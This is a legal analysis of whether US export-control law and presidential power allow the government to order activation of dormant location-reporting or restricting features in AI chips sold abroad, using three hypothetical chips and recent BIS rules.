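# Legal authority for a government to order activation of features built into sold AI chips

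## What an activation order would require

AI chips are the processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. A few American designers, above all Nvidia, dominate the market for the most capable chips and sell them to cloud companies, laboratories and governments around the world. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but smuggling has exposed the limits of those controls, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Because customs forms and inspectors have a limited ability to track chips, lawmakers and researchers have turned to functions in the chip itself that could reveal its location or stop it from working.

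A governance feature is a function in a chip, its firmware (the low-level code that runs the chip's own controllers) or its software that lets someone other than the user verify or limit how the chip is used. A feature is dormant if a sold chip contains it, or could gain it through an update, but nobody has switched it on. An activation order is a legally binding government demand to switch on a dormant feature. Whether a government may issue one depends on what the feature does, whose help activation requires and which law the government relies on.

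### Reporting and restricting

A reporting feature only sends information. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) gives as examples location and measurements of a workload, such as its size or hours of operation. A restricting feature can slow, limit or stop the chip. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a version in which a small co-processor on the chip needs a steady supply of cryptographically signed certificates from an outside party. That party stops signing the certificates if a batch of chips goes missing.

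The law treats an order to report a chip's location differently from an order to restrict the chip's use. An order to report resembles the demands for records that regulators routinely make. An order to restrict takes away some of the use of a machine the owner paid for, which raises questions about property and fair procedure that a location report mostly doesn't. CSIS noted that the 2025 draft of the Chip Security Act, a bill on chip tracking, put location checks first and left throttling for later study.

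Reporting and restricting features are not always separate in hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure that could either verify a chip's approximate location or restrict it, depending on its firmware. The power to change that firmware could belong to the chip's owner alone or to a group of states. If a government obtained a reporting feature on such hardware, a single update could turn it into a restricting one, so the wording of the order would matter a good deal.

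Nvidia stated in December 2025 that its GPUs (the processors it sells for AI work) contain no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that Nvidia's H100 has a protected execution environment that could support location checks. The chip also has counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses and power use, which could enforce a maximum set by a licence if extra logic were added. The paper rates this counter-based design as the weakest of its designs against a determined adversary, because Nvidia built the counters for debugging and firmware can access them. A more secure restricting feature, like the thousands of redundant security blocks in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), has to be designed into the silicon, which takes years. It is therefore realistic to assume that recent chips have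 a dormant reporting feature, while a dormant restricting feature is possible but would be makeshift on today's hardware.

### From order to working feature

Someone first has to write the code, or unlock code that already exists. Industry and lawmakers dispute how hard that is. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) reports an interview in which Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the Chip Security Act, said Nvidia staff had told him, though never in writing, that they could meet chip-tracking mandates. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the same mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible."

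The chip designer then signs the code with its private key. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) explains that on Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, a process called Secure Boot lets only authenticated firmware run. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), permanent boot code authenticates the firmware of one security processor, and once that processor is running, the driver on the host computer signals it to start the next. A government could write its own update, but the chip would reject it without the designer's signature. The government therefore needs the designer unless it steals the key or breaks the boot process.

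The designer in turn needs the owner's cooperation, because a signed update has no effect until it is installed. Nvidia usually ships this firmware inside its driver releases, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, and the people who run the data centre decide when to load a new driver. In a rented data centre, the cloud company controls the host machine and the person using the chip may have no say over updates, so an order addressed to the tenant would go to the wrong party.

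Last, the chip has to answer to a server. For a location check, a "landmark" server at a known address sends a challenge, the chip signs a reply with a key stored on the device, and the server times the round trip. No signal outruns light, so a quick reply puts a ceiling on the distance. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) writes the bound as

$$r = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\,\kappa\,c$$

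where $\rho$ is the round-trip time, $c$ the speed of light and $\kappa$ the fraction of that speed at which the signal travels. In optical fibre $\kappa$ is about two thirds, so a reply after two milliseconds places the chip within roughly 200 kilometres of the server. Precision depends on having servers nearby. The same paper located one chip to within 79 kilometres where landmarks were dense and another only to within 298 kilometres where they were not.

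CSIS estimates that firmware for location checks would cost under $1 million and that a worldwide network of 100 to 500 landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Nvidia could easily afford this, but the network does not exist yet, and some of the servers would have to be in countries whose governments may object. The check also depends on keeping the chip's key secret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that anyone who extracts the key can make a different chip answer in its place. The paper's more robust alternative, a secure processor and tamper-proof enclosure fitted around the chip, would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and retrofit. An order to do that would be closer to a product recall than to a software update, since someone would need physical access to every chip.

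An offline chip may never respond. The chips depend on the host machine for a network connection. CSIS lists the lawful reasons a chip might not respond: firewalls, patchy internet access, sites that operators deliberately cut off from outside networks for security, and spare chips that large cloud companies leave switched off. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates delay-based location checks as highly effective and not invasive, but concedes that they provide little information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. A hostile host can also delay replies, making a nearby chip look far away, or stop replying. A fast reply is therefore good evidence of a chip's location, but a slow or missing reply is a reason to send an inspector.

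A restricting feature that needs fresh certificates would restrict even offline chips, because a chip that receives no new certificate stops working. But the code must already be running on the chip, so the update has to be installed before smugglers get the chip, or somebody has to trick or persuade them into installing it. The feature would also affect honest offline users most. Each authorization in the *Embedded Off-Switches* design requires the chip to send out about 10 kilobytes of data, which is trivial for most sites but a concern for one designed to let no data out.

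### Command, condition and agreement

Governments can get a dormant feature switched on in three legally different ways, and public discussion tends to run them together.

Strictly speaking, only a direct command is an activation order. The government orders the designer or owner of chips already sold to act, under threat of a penalty, even though the recipient has not requested anything from the government.

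A condition applies to a future permission. The company may ship its next batch, or move a chip to a new country, provided that it switches the feature on, and it can forgo the permission if it finds the terms intolerable. Export regulators are more familiar with conditions than with activation orders, and the bills in Congress have mostly used conditions. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the Act's committee text, which applies its duty to chips that somebody exports or moves to or within a foreign country. A chip that stays in place with the same owner and the same use needs no new permission, so the government cannot use a condition to get its feature activated unless the owner wants permission for something else.

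A company may also agree to act under pressure, without an order. On November 30, 2026, the day before its chief executive was due to face Congress over reports that advanced chips had reached China, Nvidia announced that it would require cloud providers outside the United States that rent out its chips to use its monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's description of the announcement as a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls. Nvidia presented the requirement as its own policy and did not cite a government order.

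A command, a condition on a permission and an informal understanding differ in what happens to a company that refuses, though all three may feel the same to a cloud company in Kuala Lumpur that receives a notice and has an engineer install something. A company that defies a valid command can face fines or prosecution. One that declines a condition loses the permission. One that backs out of an informal understanding loses goodwill, and perhaps makes a command more likely next time, but there may be no legal duty to enforce. Nvidia's success in getting customers to install tracking software is therefore weak evidence that the government could have ordered it.

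### Why a president needs a law

An American president cannot order a private company to act merely because the matter is urgent. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, the steelworkers' union called a national strike for April 9, 1952. A few hours before it was to begin, President Harry Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running, because nearly all weapons needed steel. The companies obeyed under protest and sued, and within two months the Court ruled for them, six to three.

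Justice Hugo Black, writing for the Court, held that the President's power "must stem either from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself." The government conceded that it was not relying on a statute. Two statutes allowed seizures, but their conditions had not been met, and the government called one of them, a section of the Defense Production Act, too cumbersome for the crisis. Congress had also considered and rejected a general power to seize strike-bound plants in 1947. Black found no authority in the Constitution either. The President's command of the armed forces did not allow him to take private property to keep production going, and his duty to execute the laws did not allow him to make them. Black did not doubt that Congress could have authorized the seizure.

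Lawyers now rely less on Black's opinion than on Justice Robert Jackson's concurrence, which, according to scholars whom FindLaw's *Implied Executive Powers* quotes, the Court has cited in every significant later case on the balance between president and Congress. Jackson sorted presidential acts by their relation to what Congress has done:

- With Congress's express or implied authorization, the President's power is at its maximum, and a challenger carries a heavy burden.
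- Where Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the President acts in a "zone of twilight", and the result is likely to turn on events more than on abstract theory.
- Against Congress's express or implied will, the President's power is "at its lowest ebb", and the order survives only if the Constitution puts the subject beyond Congress's control.

Truman's order fell in the last group because Congress had set methods for seizing industrial property and he had used none of them.

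The case's rule is less absolute than it sometimes sounds. According to the encyclopedia.com entry *Youngstown Sheet & Tube CO. v. Sawyer*, only Black and Justice William O. Douglas insisted on specific authority in a statute or the Constitution. Justice Tom Clark thought a president must follow Congress's procedures where they exist, but where there are none, the power to act depends on the gravity of the emergency.

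A president might cite only national security and order Nvidia to sign and release an update that could shut chips down. Truman seized steel mills, whereas this order would leave the property where it was and require the company to use its engineers and signing key. That difference would not make the order lawful, because Justice Black's objection was to a president making law. Nvidia would argue that Congress has legislated at length on exports, emergencies and defence production, and that the President must act under those statutes or not at all. The government would reply that none of them mentions code in sold chips, which leaves the matter in Justice Jackson's "zone of twilight", where the division of power between Congress and the President is uncertain. That reply is stronger than any argument Truman had, but it would be a weak basis for a policy. The chips' being abroad would help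 the government less than one might expect. Jackson would have given the President wide latitude to use the armed forces against the outside world, but little to use them in a domestic labour dispute, and an order to a company in California is domestic even if the chip is in Shenzhen.

The obvious candidate for authorizing an activation order is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the main US law on exports of civilian goods with military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers it through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Those rules also cover reexports, from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, which change a chip's user or use within one foreign country. US agencies summarize this approach as "the law follows the goods", a phrase Avellar and Grunewald quote.

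### Three test chips

How far any statute reaches is easiest to see with specific examples, here three hypothetical chips of the same recent model. Each chip has both kinds of dormant feature, and a separate signed update would activate each one. The first update would let the chip respond to landmark servers. The second would make the chip require a new certificate at intervals, and slow down or stop without one. Nvidia denies that its GPUs contain kill switches, so assuming that the chips have the restricting feature is less safe than assuming that they have the other.

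An American cloud company owns the Virginia chip and runs it in a data centre there. American courts have jurisdiction over the designer, the owner and the engineer who would load the driver, so the technical steps pose no great problem. The legal difficulty is that the chip has not been exported and nobody plans to export it.

The Malaysia chip was lawfully sold to a foreign cloud company, which runs it in Malaysia and rents out its computing power. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that Malaysia and Singapore are already subject to new US rules on remote access to GPU servers. The US government has direct jurisdiction over the chip's designer, but the owner must install the update. The owner is a foreign company that must obey its own government, although it probably also wants drivers, repairs and next year's chips.

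The diverted chip has been smuggled to China. A 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with Super Micro, an American server builder, illustrates how this can happen. As Avellar and Grunewald recount it, the conspirators allegedly staged non-working replica servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, in place of equipment already on its way to China, and one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. After such a fraud, the chip is still recorded as being in a building it has left, and the designer may not know which serial numbers to look for. The chip's holder has good reason to block the landmark servers and refuse any update that looks like a governance feature. An update to activate the feature is most likely to reach the chip in a driver release that the holder wants for some other reason.

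## What export control law reaches after a chip is sold abroad

The Export Control Reform Act gives the President control over the movement of goods and over a narrow set of activities. Under section 4812 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, the President "shall control" the export, reexport and in-country transfer of items subject to US jurisdiction, whether by Americans or foreigners. The President also controls the activities of US persons anywhere in the world, but only those related to nuclear explosive devices, missiles, chemical or biological weapons, plants that make precursors for chemical weapons, foreign maritime nuclear projects, and foreign military, security or intelligence services. AI chips are not on that list, so this second power does not cover an Nvidia engineer who maintains chips for a Malaysian bank, although it might cover one who maintained them for the Chinese army.

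### The Commerce Secretary's tools

Section 4813 of the U.S. Code gives the Secretary of Commerce, who acts through BIS, the means of running these controls. The paragraphs that matter most for an activation order direct the Secretary to:

- require licences for exports, reexports and in-country transfers, attach conditions to them, and suspend or revoke them (paragraph 5);
- "require measures for compliance with the export controls" (paragraph 7);
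- "require and obtain" necessary information from both US and foreign persons (paragraph 8);
- require "identification of items" under control, as far as feasible, to help enforcement (paragraph 9);
- "inspect, search, detain, or seize" controlled items, or issue temporary denial orders concerning them (paragraph 10);
- "undertake any other action as is necessary to carry out this subchapter", provided that no other law prohibits it (paragraph 16).

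The Secretary can also notify a single company that it needs a licence to export something. In August 2022, BIS notified Nvidia that it needed one to ship its A100 and H100 chips to China. BIS can therefore act against one chip designer within days, without writing a general rule. Such a notice stops shipments until the company gets a licence, but it doesn't require the company to do anything to the chips it has already shipped. Neither section mentions changing how a sold item works.

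The ninth of the ten general prohibitions in the export regulations, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), forbids anyone to violate an order that BIS issues under the regulations. Wilful violations of ECRA carry up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. Whether an activation order would be valid depends on how far the Secretary's powers extend beyond the movement of goods.

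### A chip that stays in its rack

US jurisdiction over a chip continues after somebody abroad buys it, even if the chip was never in the United States. This matters because Nvidia has most of its chips made in Taiwan. BIS regulates those chips through its foreign direct product rules, which cover certain foreign-made goods whose makers used American technology, software or equipment. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the newest chip rule, notes that BIS has kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing. A chip shipped directly from Taiwan to Malaysia is therefore still subject to American export rules.

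However, jurisdiction over an item does not give the government power over everything its owner does with it. ECRA controls three events, which are defined in the U.S. Code (2021). An export includes sending an item out of the United States "in any manner". A reexport includes sending it from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer is any change in its "end-use or end user" inside one foreign country. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person can also count as an export or a reexport. Owning or running a chip is not one of these events, so a Malaysian company can run the same chip for the same purpose for five years without doing anything that ECRA controls.

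In-country transfer is the definition that could be read most broadly, because a cloud company's customers change all the time. If every new tenant counted as a new end user, BIS would have had licensing power over most of the foreign cloud industry for years. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS instead advised in January 2009 that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its regulations, and it reaffirmed that position in 2014. BIS has since narrowed the exemption but not abandoned it, so taking on a new tenant is still not generally a controlled event.

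Software updates complicate this picture because sending one to a chip abroad is itself an export. ECRA defines an "item" to include software, and an export includes a transmission, so Nvidia exports a driver when it sends one from California to a data centre in Kuala Lumpur. Whether the driver needs a licence depends on its classification and destination, but BIS can regulate each update that leaves the country. It could block a driver, or license it only if it contains a reporting feature, but it could not use this power to make Nvidia write and send a driver against its will.

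The same point gives BIS unusual power over a restricting feature that is already running. Suppose a chip needs a new certificate every month. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), published in the Federal Register in December 2024, clarified its controls on software keys that allow access to hardware. A monthly certificate looks much like such a key. If BIS treated it as one, each renewal sent from the United States would be a new export, and BIS could stop the chip by refusing to license the next certificate. This power does not help with activation, because the chip needs no certificates until someone switches the feature on.

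### Whether the general clauses fill the gap

The government's best argument is about enforcement. The law forbids the Malaysian owner ever to move its chip to China without a licence, and BIS cannot enforce this without some way of learning that the chip has moved. On this view, a location check is an ordinary "measure for compliance" under paragraph 7, and the chip's reply is information under paragraph 8, which Congress extended to foreign persons. The check also identifies the item, because the chip signs its reply with its own key, and CSIS's low estimate of the firmware's cost suggests that this is feasible, as paragraph 9 requires.

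Other parts of the statute support this reading. In section 4811, Congress declared that enforcement requires "robust capabilities in monitoring" and the ability to "swiftly interdict unapproved transfers". Section 4814 tells agencies to review policies for end-use monitoring, which would make little sense if BIS's authority over an item ended when it arrived. Congress could hardly have listed every enforcement technique BIS might need for future goods, and paragraph 16 allows "any other action", so the government does not need to find location checks named in the list.

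Nvidia's best reply is that these powers are all means of carrying out the controls set out in section 4812. Section 4813 opens with the words "In carrying out this subchapter". Paragraph 7 concerns compliance with controls "established under this subchapter", and paragraph 16 covers actions necessary to carry it out. For AI chips, the subchapter establishes controls on exports, reexports and in-country transfers. An owner that has left its chip in the same rack is already complying with all of them. If BIS could regulate a stationary item because the owner might one day move it, the careful definitions of those three events would hardly limit anything.

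A passage on weapons in section 4813 strengthens this reply. It requires licences for activities by US persons that may support the "operation, installation, maintenance, repair" of nuclear, missile, chemical and biological items, including items that ECRA doesn't otherwise control. So Congress knew how to regulate work on equipment already in place, and it did so for a short list of weapons. Even for those weapons, it required people to get permission before helping and did not give the Secretary power to order them to do the work.

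ECRA also limits the government's use of export controls. Section 4811 permits them only after "full consideration of the impact on the economy" and only to the extent necessary. Officials may use the powers only to further all the listed objectives, which include keeping American companies competitive abroad. Foreign customers' fear of a remotely controlled chip is directly relevant to that objective. These limits matter less because companies cannot easily sue over them, since ECRA exempts most BIS decisions from ordinary court review.

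The text gives reasonable support for ordering the designer to switch on a reporting feature, at least in chips whose reexport the law restricts, because the order would gather evidence about a specific prohibited event. But the word "information" may not cover such an order. Regulators often make companies hand over records, and sometimes make them create records, but writing firmware, signing it and getting customers to install it is much more than that. It is plausible that BIS would try it and that Nvidia would refuse, expecting a serious argument in court.

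A restricting feature is much harder to justify for a chip in lawful use, because slowing that chip down doesn't detect a violation or bring anyone into compliance. The government would have a stronger case for a feature that stopped the chip only after it left its permitted country, since it could describe the feature as interdicting an unapproved transfer. It might also compare the stop to a detention or seizure under paragraph 10, where the power over controlled items, read literally, doesn't depend on a suspected violation. But that paragraph authorizes the Secretary to detain and seize, and reading it to let the Secretary make a private company build the means of seizure and carry it out would be a considerable stretch. Paragraph 16 similarly lets the Secretary take necessary action but doesn't say that the Secretary may require anyone else to take it.

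### Records and end-use checks

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has firmer authority over records. Its general prohibitions direct exporters to document every export from the United States under Part 762 of the regulations, and companies must generally keep the records for five years. BIS can ask Nvidia or a server builder what it sold, who bought it and where it shipped the goods. With serial numbers, BIS can compare those records with chips found elsewhere.

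BIS's power to demand information becomes more useful if Nvidia collects data for its own reasons, as with its new Fleet Intelligence requirement for foreign cloud providers. If the software records where a chip is, BIS can demand the records as information necessary to enforce the ban on unlicensed reexports. It would not need to argue about activation, because Nvidia would already have collected the data under its contract with the customer. A company that wants to keep its customers' locations from the government therefore has a reason not to collect them.

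BIS can also conduct an end-use check, in which an officer visits to confirm that an item is where the exporter said it would be and that the right company is using it for the right purpose. ECRA's text sets no geographical limit on the power to inspect items, but American officials have no police powers abroad, so a visit depends on the host government and the owner letting them in. When BIS cannot complete a check, it can place the company on its Unverified List, which makes further purchases harder. The replica servers in the Super Micro indictment show how a visit can fail even when officers are let in. An empty server case would have been less likely to fool a location check, which is a good policy argument for a reporting feature. But that leaves open whether BIS may order one, since the power to inspect a server does not obviously include the power to make somebody alter it so that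 inspection becomes unnecessary.

### Servicing a smuggled chip

General Prohibition Ten, in section 736.2(b)(10) of the regulations, covers illegally exported goods. A person who knows of the violation may not sell, buy or transfer the item, or "store, use, loan, dispose of, transport, forward, or otherwise service" it. A broker who finances the resale, a data centre that houses the chip and a repair shop that fixes it can all break the law if they know the chip was exported illegally.

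This BIS rule also fills part of the gap that the three controlled events leave. Because it covers "use" and "store," it continues to apply to a smuggled chip in China even if nobody moves the chip again.

The rule prohibits people from knowingly dealing with an illegally exported chip, but it does not require anyone to disable the chip. This complicates an activation order, because updating a chip is a way of dealing with it. Suppose Nvidia learns the serial number of a chip diverted to China and prepares a driver for it that fixes some bugs and switches on a location check. Sending that driver would probably count as servicing an item that Nvidia knows was exported illegally. Nvidia could argue that an update that only shut the chip down would not be a service to anyone, but few compliance lawyers would want to test that argument. The update would also be an export of software to China,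 which might need a separate licence.

Under Part 764 of the regulations, BIS can permit dealings that General Prohibition Ten would otherwise forbid, and it can also license the software export. Nvidia could therefore update a smuggled chip with BIS's authorization, but not without it, even if its intentions were good.

Whether Nvidia can lawfully support a chip after it is sold abroad depends largely on what the company knows. Its regulators define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability, and they can infer it from a company's wilful avoidance of the facts. Still, a company that posts one driver for all its customers does not necessarily know that a particular smuggled chip will receive it. If a reporting feature showed that a chip in Shenzhen had the serial number of one sold to Malaysia, Nvidia would have strong reason to believe that a violation had occurred, and General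 Prohibition Ten would bar it from knowingly supporting that chip. A location in China would not be proof by itself, because a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register set terms for licensing some chip sales there, including customer screening by the buyer.

Refusing all support also hinders enforcement. If Nvidia cuts off a diverted chip as soon as it learns of the smuggling, the holder stops getting ordinary driver updates, but the government also loses its best chance of getting a governance feature installed. BIS would have to choose between denying support and preserving that chance in each case, or at least for each group of chips.

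### The November 2026 remote access rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has recently shown how broadly it thinks it can interpret the three events. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, meaning that it took effect, on November 19, 2026, before the public could comment on it. Comments are open until January 19, 2027. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the rule runs to 132 pages and that the Commerce Department relied on ECRA to skip the usual notice and comment. Because of an executive order, the text mostly uses "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

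The rule targets a legal route around the chip controls. A company based in China that could not buy advanced chips could rent them in a third country, and under BIS's old view of cloud computing no export had occurred. The new section 744.24 regulates the chip's end use rather than declaring the rental an export. An exporter, reexporter or transferor needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre that will provide a significant volume of computing power to companies that have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent with headquarters, in Macau or Country Group D:5. That group is BIS's list of more than 20 countries under US arms embargoes, including China. The requirement applies wherever the data centre is located, but commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt.

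A significant volume means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, or TPP, according to Morrison Foerster. TPP is roughly a chip's peak trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold works out at

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}800} \approx 760$$

H100s, a small part of a large data centre. BIS adds together the capacity of linked data centres that work as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by spreading a Chinese customer's work across several buildings.

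The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. The requirement covers transfers within those countries as well as shipments to them. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter, reexporter or transferor meets reporting requirements. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser.

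#### Chips already installed

The rule applies to chips already installed only when their owners do certain things with them. If a data centre received its chips lawfully and later starts providing significant computing power to a company based in China, whoever makes the transfer, such as the owner or operator, must get a licence. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even to a holder who was not party to the original sale. ECRA defines an in-country transfer to include a change in end use, so BIS can require a licence even though the chip has not moved.

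BIS's legal authority is less certain over data centres that were already serving such customers when the rule came out. They must obtain a licence within 90 days of the effective date, by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions", even if the use of their chips has not changed. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's assertions about the legal status of these earlier deployments contestable. The choice of threat also suggests legal doubt, because BIS can restrict a company's future purchases without proving that its present conduct breaks the law. It can therefore put pressure on these data centres even if a court would not accept that continuing an existing service is a transfer.

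This is the best recent evidence of how BIS reads ECRA, and both sides of the activation argument can use it. The government can cite a rule that gives owners of installed chips new duties years after the sale. Nvidia can point out that BIS made an effort to find a change of end use, and that where it had none, it threatened future exports. If BIS believed it could regulate any chip under its jurisdiction at any time, it could have written a simpler rule.

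#### Audits and location checks

BIS's summary of the rule describes licences, due diligence on customers, and reporting by those who use the exemption for American companies. It does not mention audits of installed chips, location checks or any other governance feature. The licence requirement in section 744.24 depends on what a company knows about its customers, not on any such feature. The rule's heading lists Part 762, on record-keeping, among the amended parts, but keeping a record about a chip does not require changing its firmware.

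A location check would do little to enforce the remote access control. A chip in Johor gives the same location whether its tenant is in Shenzhen or Kuala Lumpur. To detect the difference, a governance feature would have to report something about the workload or the tenant, which is more intrusive and easier to evade through a shell company. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the aim is to align remote access with the existing controls on physical shipment. Location checks suit controls on physical shipment much better, so BIS could more naturally make them a condition of the licences that the rule requires in the five countries with a high risk of diversion.

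### How the three test chips fare

The Virginia chip is subject to the regulations but almost immune from an activation order under ECRA. Its owner can move it to Texas, sell it to another American company or put it to a new use, and none of these is an in-country transfer, because the definition covers only changes within a foreign country. Renting it to a foreign customer does not by itself export it either. BIS could demand records if it suspected that the owner was about to ship the chip abroad, and could seize the chip if it found it on the way to a smuggler. It could also require a location check before licensing the sale of the used server to a buyer in Jakarta. None of these powers covers chips that stay in the country, so the government would need authority from outside export control law to activate features across American data centres.

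As long as the owner of the Malaysia chip keeps it in place and rents it to local hospitals, the new rule requires no licence, so BIS would have to rely on the general clauses to order activation. It has a respectable argument for the reporting feature but a poor one for the restricting feature. BIS could direct the order to Nvidia, over which American courts plainly have jurisdiction. Congress's references to foreign persons provide some support for an order to the Malaysian owner, but BIS's main way to enforce it would be to cut off future supplies.

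But if the owner sells the chip to another Malaysian company, the sale is an in-country transfer, which has needed a licence since November 19 unless the buyer qualifies for the exemption for American companies. The owner also needs a licence if it begins renting the equivalent of 800 H100s to a company based in China. Renting that company only 300 does not require one, unless linked data centres push the total over the threshold. BIS has an opportunity to ask for activation whenever the owner needs permission, but not if the owner has no Chinese customers and no plans to sell or expand.

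The legal case for activating a restricting feature is strongest when the chip has been smuggled. The holder has no lawful use for the chip, since using it with knowledge of the smuggling is itself a violation, and ECRA allows the Secretary to seize controlled items. An order to disable the chip would therefore take away nothing the holder was entitled to. But the order would have to go to Nvidia, and the power to seize a smuggled chip is not an express power to compel its designer to act. If Nvidia were willing, BIS could solve the rest of the legal problem by authorizing the update under General Prohibition Ten and licensing the export of the software, though the holder would still have to install it.

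## Using licences and future sales to obtain activation

BIS may never need to test whether it can order activation, because companies that buy advanced chips repeatedly need its permission. For example, a Malaysian cloud company that wants another thousand chips now has to get a licence, and BIS can ask for a working location check in return.

### Conditions in a licence

ECRA lets the Commerce Secretary attach conditions to licences, and *Part 750* of the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) export regulations, which covers the handling of applications, describes how officials and applicants arrive at them. BIS may ask an applicant to "accept proposed conditions or riders", and the Departments of Defense, Energy and State may recommend others. If BIS intends to refuse a licence, it must tell the applicant what changes, if any, would make it reconsider. The applicant then has 20 days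 to respond, and BIS can suspend its usual 90-day limit while it negotiates and gets the foreign buyer's agreement. BIS could therefore tell an applicant that it will refuse a shipment to Johor unless the buyer switches on location reporting.

The exporter is responsible for meeting the licence's terms, except those that BIS directs at someone else, such as the buyer. The exporter must tell the buyer in writing which terms apply to the buyer and, if the licence requires it, get a written acknowledgement. This division of responsibility suits the technology fairly well, since the buyer has to install the update and keep the chip online. It works less well when the exporter is a server builder, which can't sign Nvidia's firmware. A condition requiring activation is then useless unless Nvidia has already released the update or agrees to release it.

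The Unfunded Mandates Reform Act requires the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, to identify any mandates, or duties, that a bill would impose on private companies. In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (May 1, 2026), CBO concluded that new requirements to "obtain or maintain an export license" are not mandates, even if they concern security features on chips. It reasoned that there is "no presumption of approval" for an export, reexport or in-country transfer. A new condition therefore doesn't take away anything a company could have counted on.

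CBO did find a mandate elsewhere in the bill. Companies that make, sell or transfer advanced chips but don't need a licence would have to give the Commerce Department information on request. CBO expected the companies to have this information already, and expected the cost of providing it to be below the Act's 2026 threshold of $214 million.

This is budget accounting, which courts don't have to follow. It describes a company applying for a licence quite well, but it fits much less well if the condition concerns a chip the company already owns, because an owner doesn't ordinarily need BIS's approval to keep using a chip.

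### Asking about chips sold earlier

Suppose the owner of the Malaysia chip applies for 2,000 more, and BIS says it will approve them only if the company activates location reporting in the 3,000 it already has. Part 750 does not directly address this kind of demand. It describes a condition as a limit on the export that a licence authorizes, and a requirement about other chips does not naturally fit that description.

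However, the same rules tell BIS to consider "the reliability of each party to the transaction", and whether a buyer can account for its last delivery is strong evidence of its reliability. BIS might not need to write a condition, because it could ask for location reports on the existing chips as supporting evidence before it decides. A demand for reporting on earlier chips therefore looks defensible, at least when the same company owns the old chips and wants the new ones. A demand to activate a feature that restricts the old chips is harder to connect to the new shipment, though BIS could argue that a buyer who accepts such a feature is a safer customer.

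The argument is weaker for broader demands. If Nvidia applied to ship chips to Jakarta, BIS might ask it to activate the feature in every chip it had ever sold in Malaysia. Nvidia could promise to write and sign an update, but its Malaysian customers would not be parties to the Jakarta licence, and the licence would not oblige them to install it. Such a demand would be close to an activation order, and Nvidia could object that ECRA does not authorize one. But it might not object, because an applicant that wants to ship chips this year has little reason to spend the year arguing about BIS's authority. A legally doubtful condition could therefore last a long time without a court reviewing it.

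### Changing a licence after the chips arrive

Part 750 makes every licence subject to "revision, suspension, or revocation, in whole or in part, without notice". Until 2011 the rules limited this power to cases of a known or imminent violation. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Amendment to the Export Administration Regulations* (2011) removed that limit so that the government could also stop licensed exports in which it later acquired an interest, including a foreign policy interest.

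Licences generally last four years, so BIS has considerable power over a buyer that is still waiting for deliveries. If a licence covers 10,000 chips and 6,000 have arrived, BIS can revise it so that the other 4,000 may be exported only if all 10,000 will report their location. The buyer can still refuse and keep the 6,000 chips it has unchanged.

The revision alone probably couldn't bind the owner of the 6,000. Part 750 describes stopping a shipment at any stage and ordering cargo in transit to be returned or unloaded at a port, but it doesn't mention goods that have reached the buyer. The 2011 amendment's stated purpose was to prevent transactions, which BIS can't do once a transaction is finished.

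The better reading of Part 750 is that a licence's original conditions stay with the chip after delivery, while conditions added later do not apply unless the owner accepts them. One paragraph releases exporters who have already shipped, and "foreign consignees who have agreed to such conditions", from licence conditions once the item no longer needs a licence. That release would be unnecessary if conditions ended at delivery. But it refers to consignees who have agreed, and a buyer has not agreed to a term that BIS wrote after the sale.

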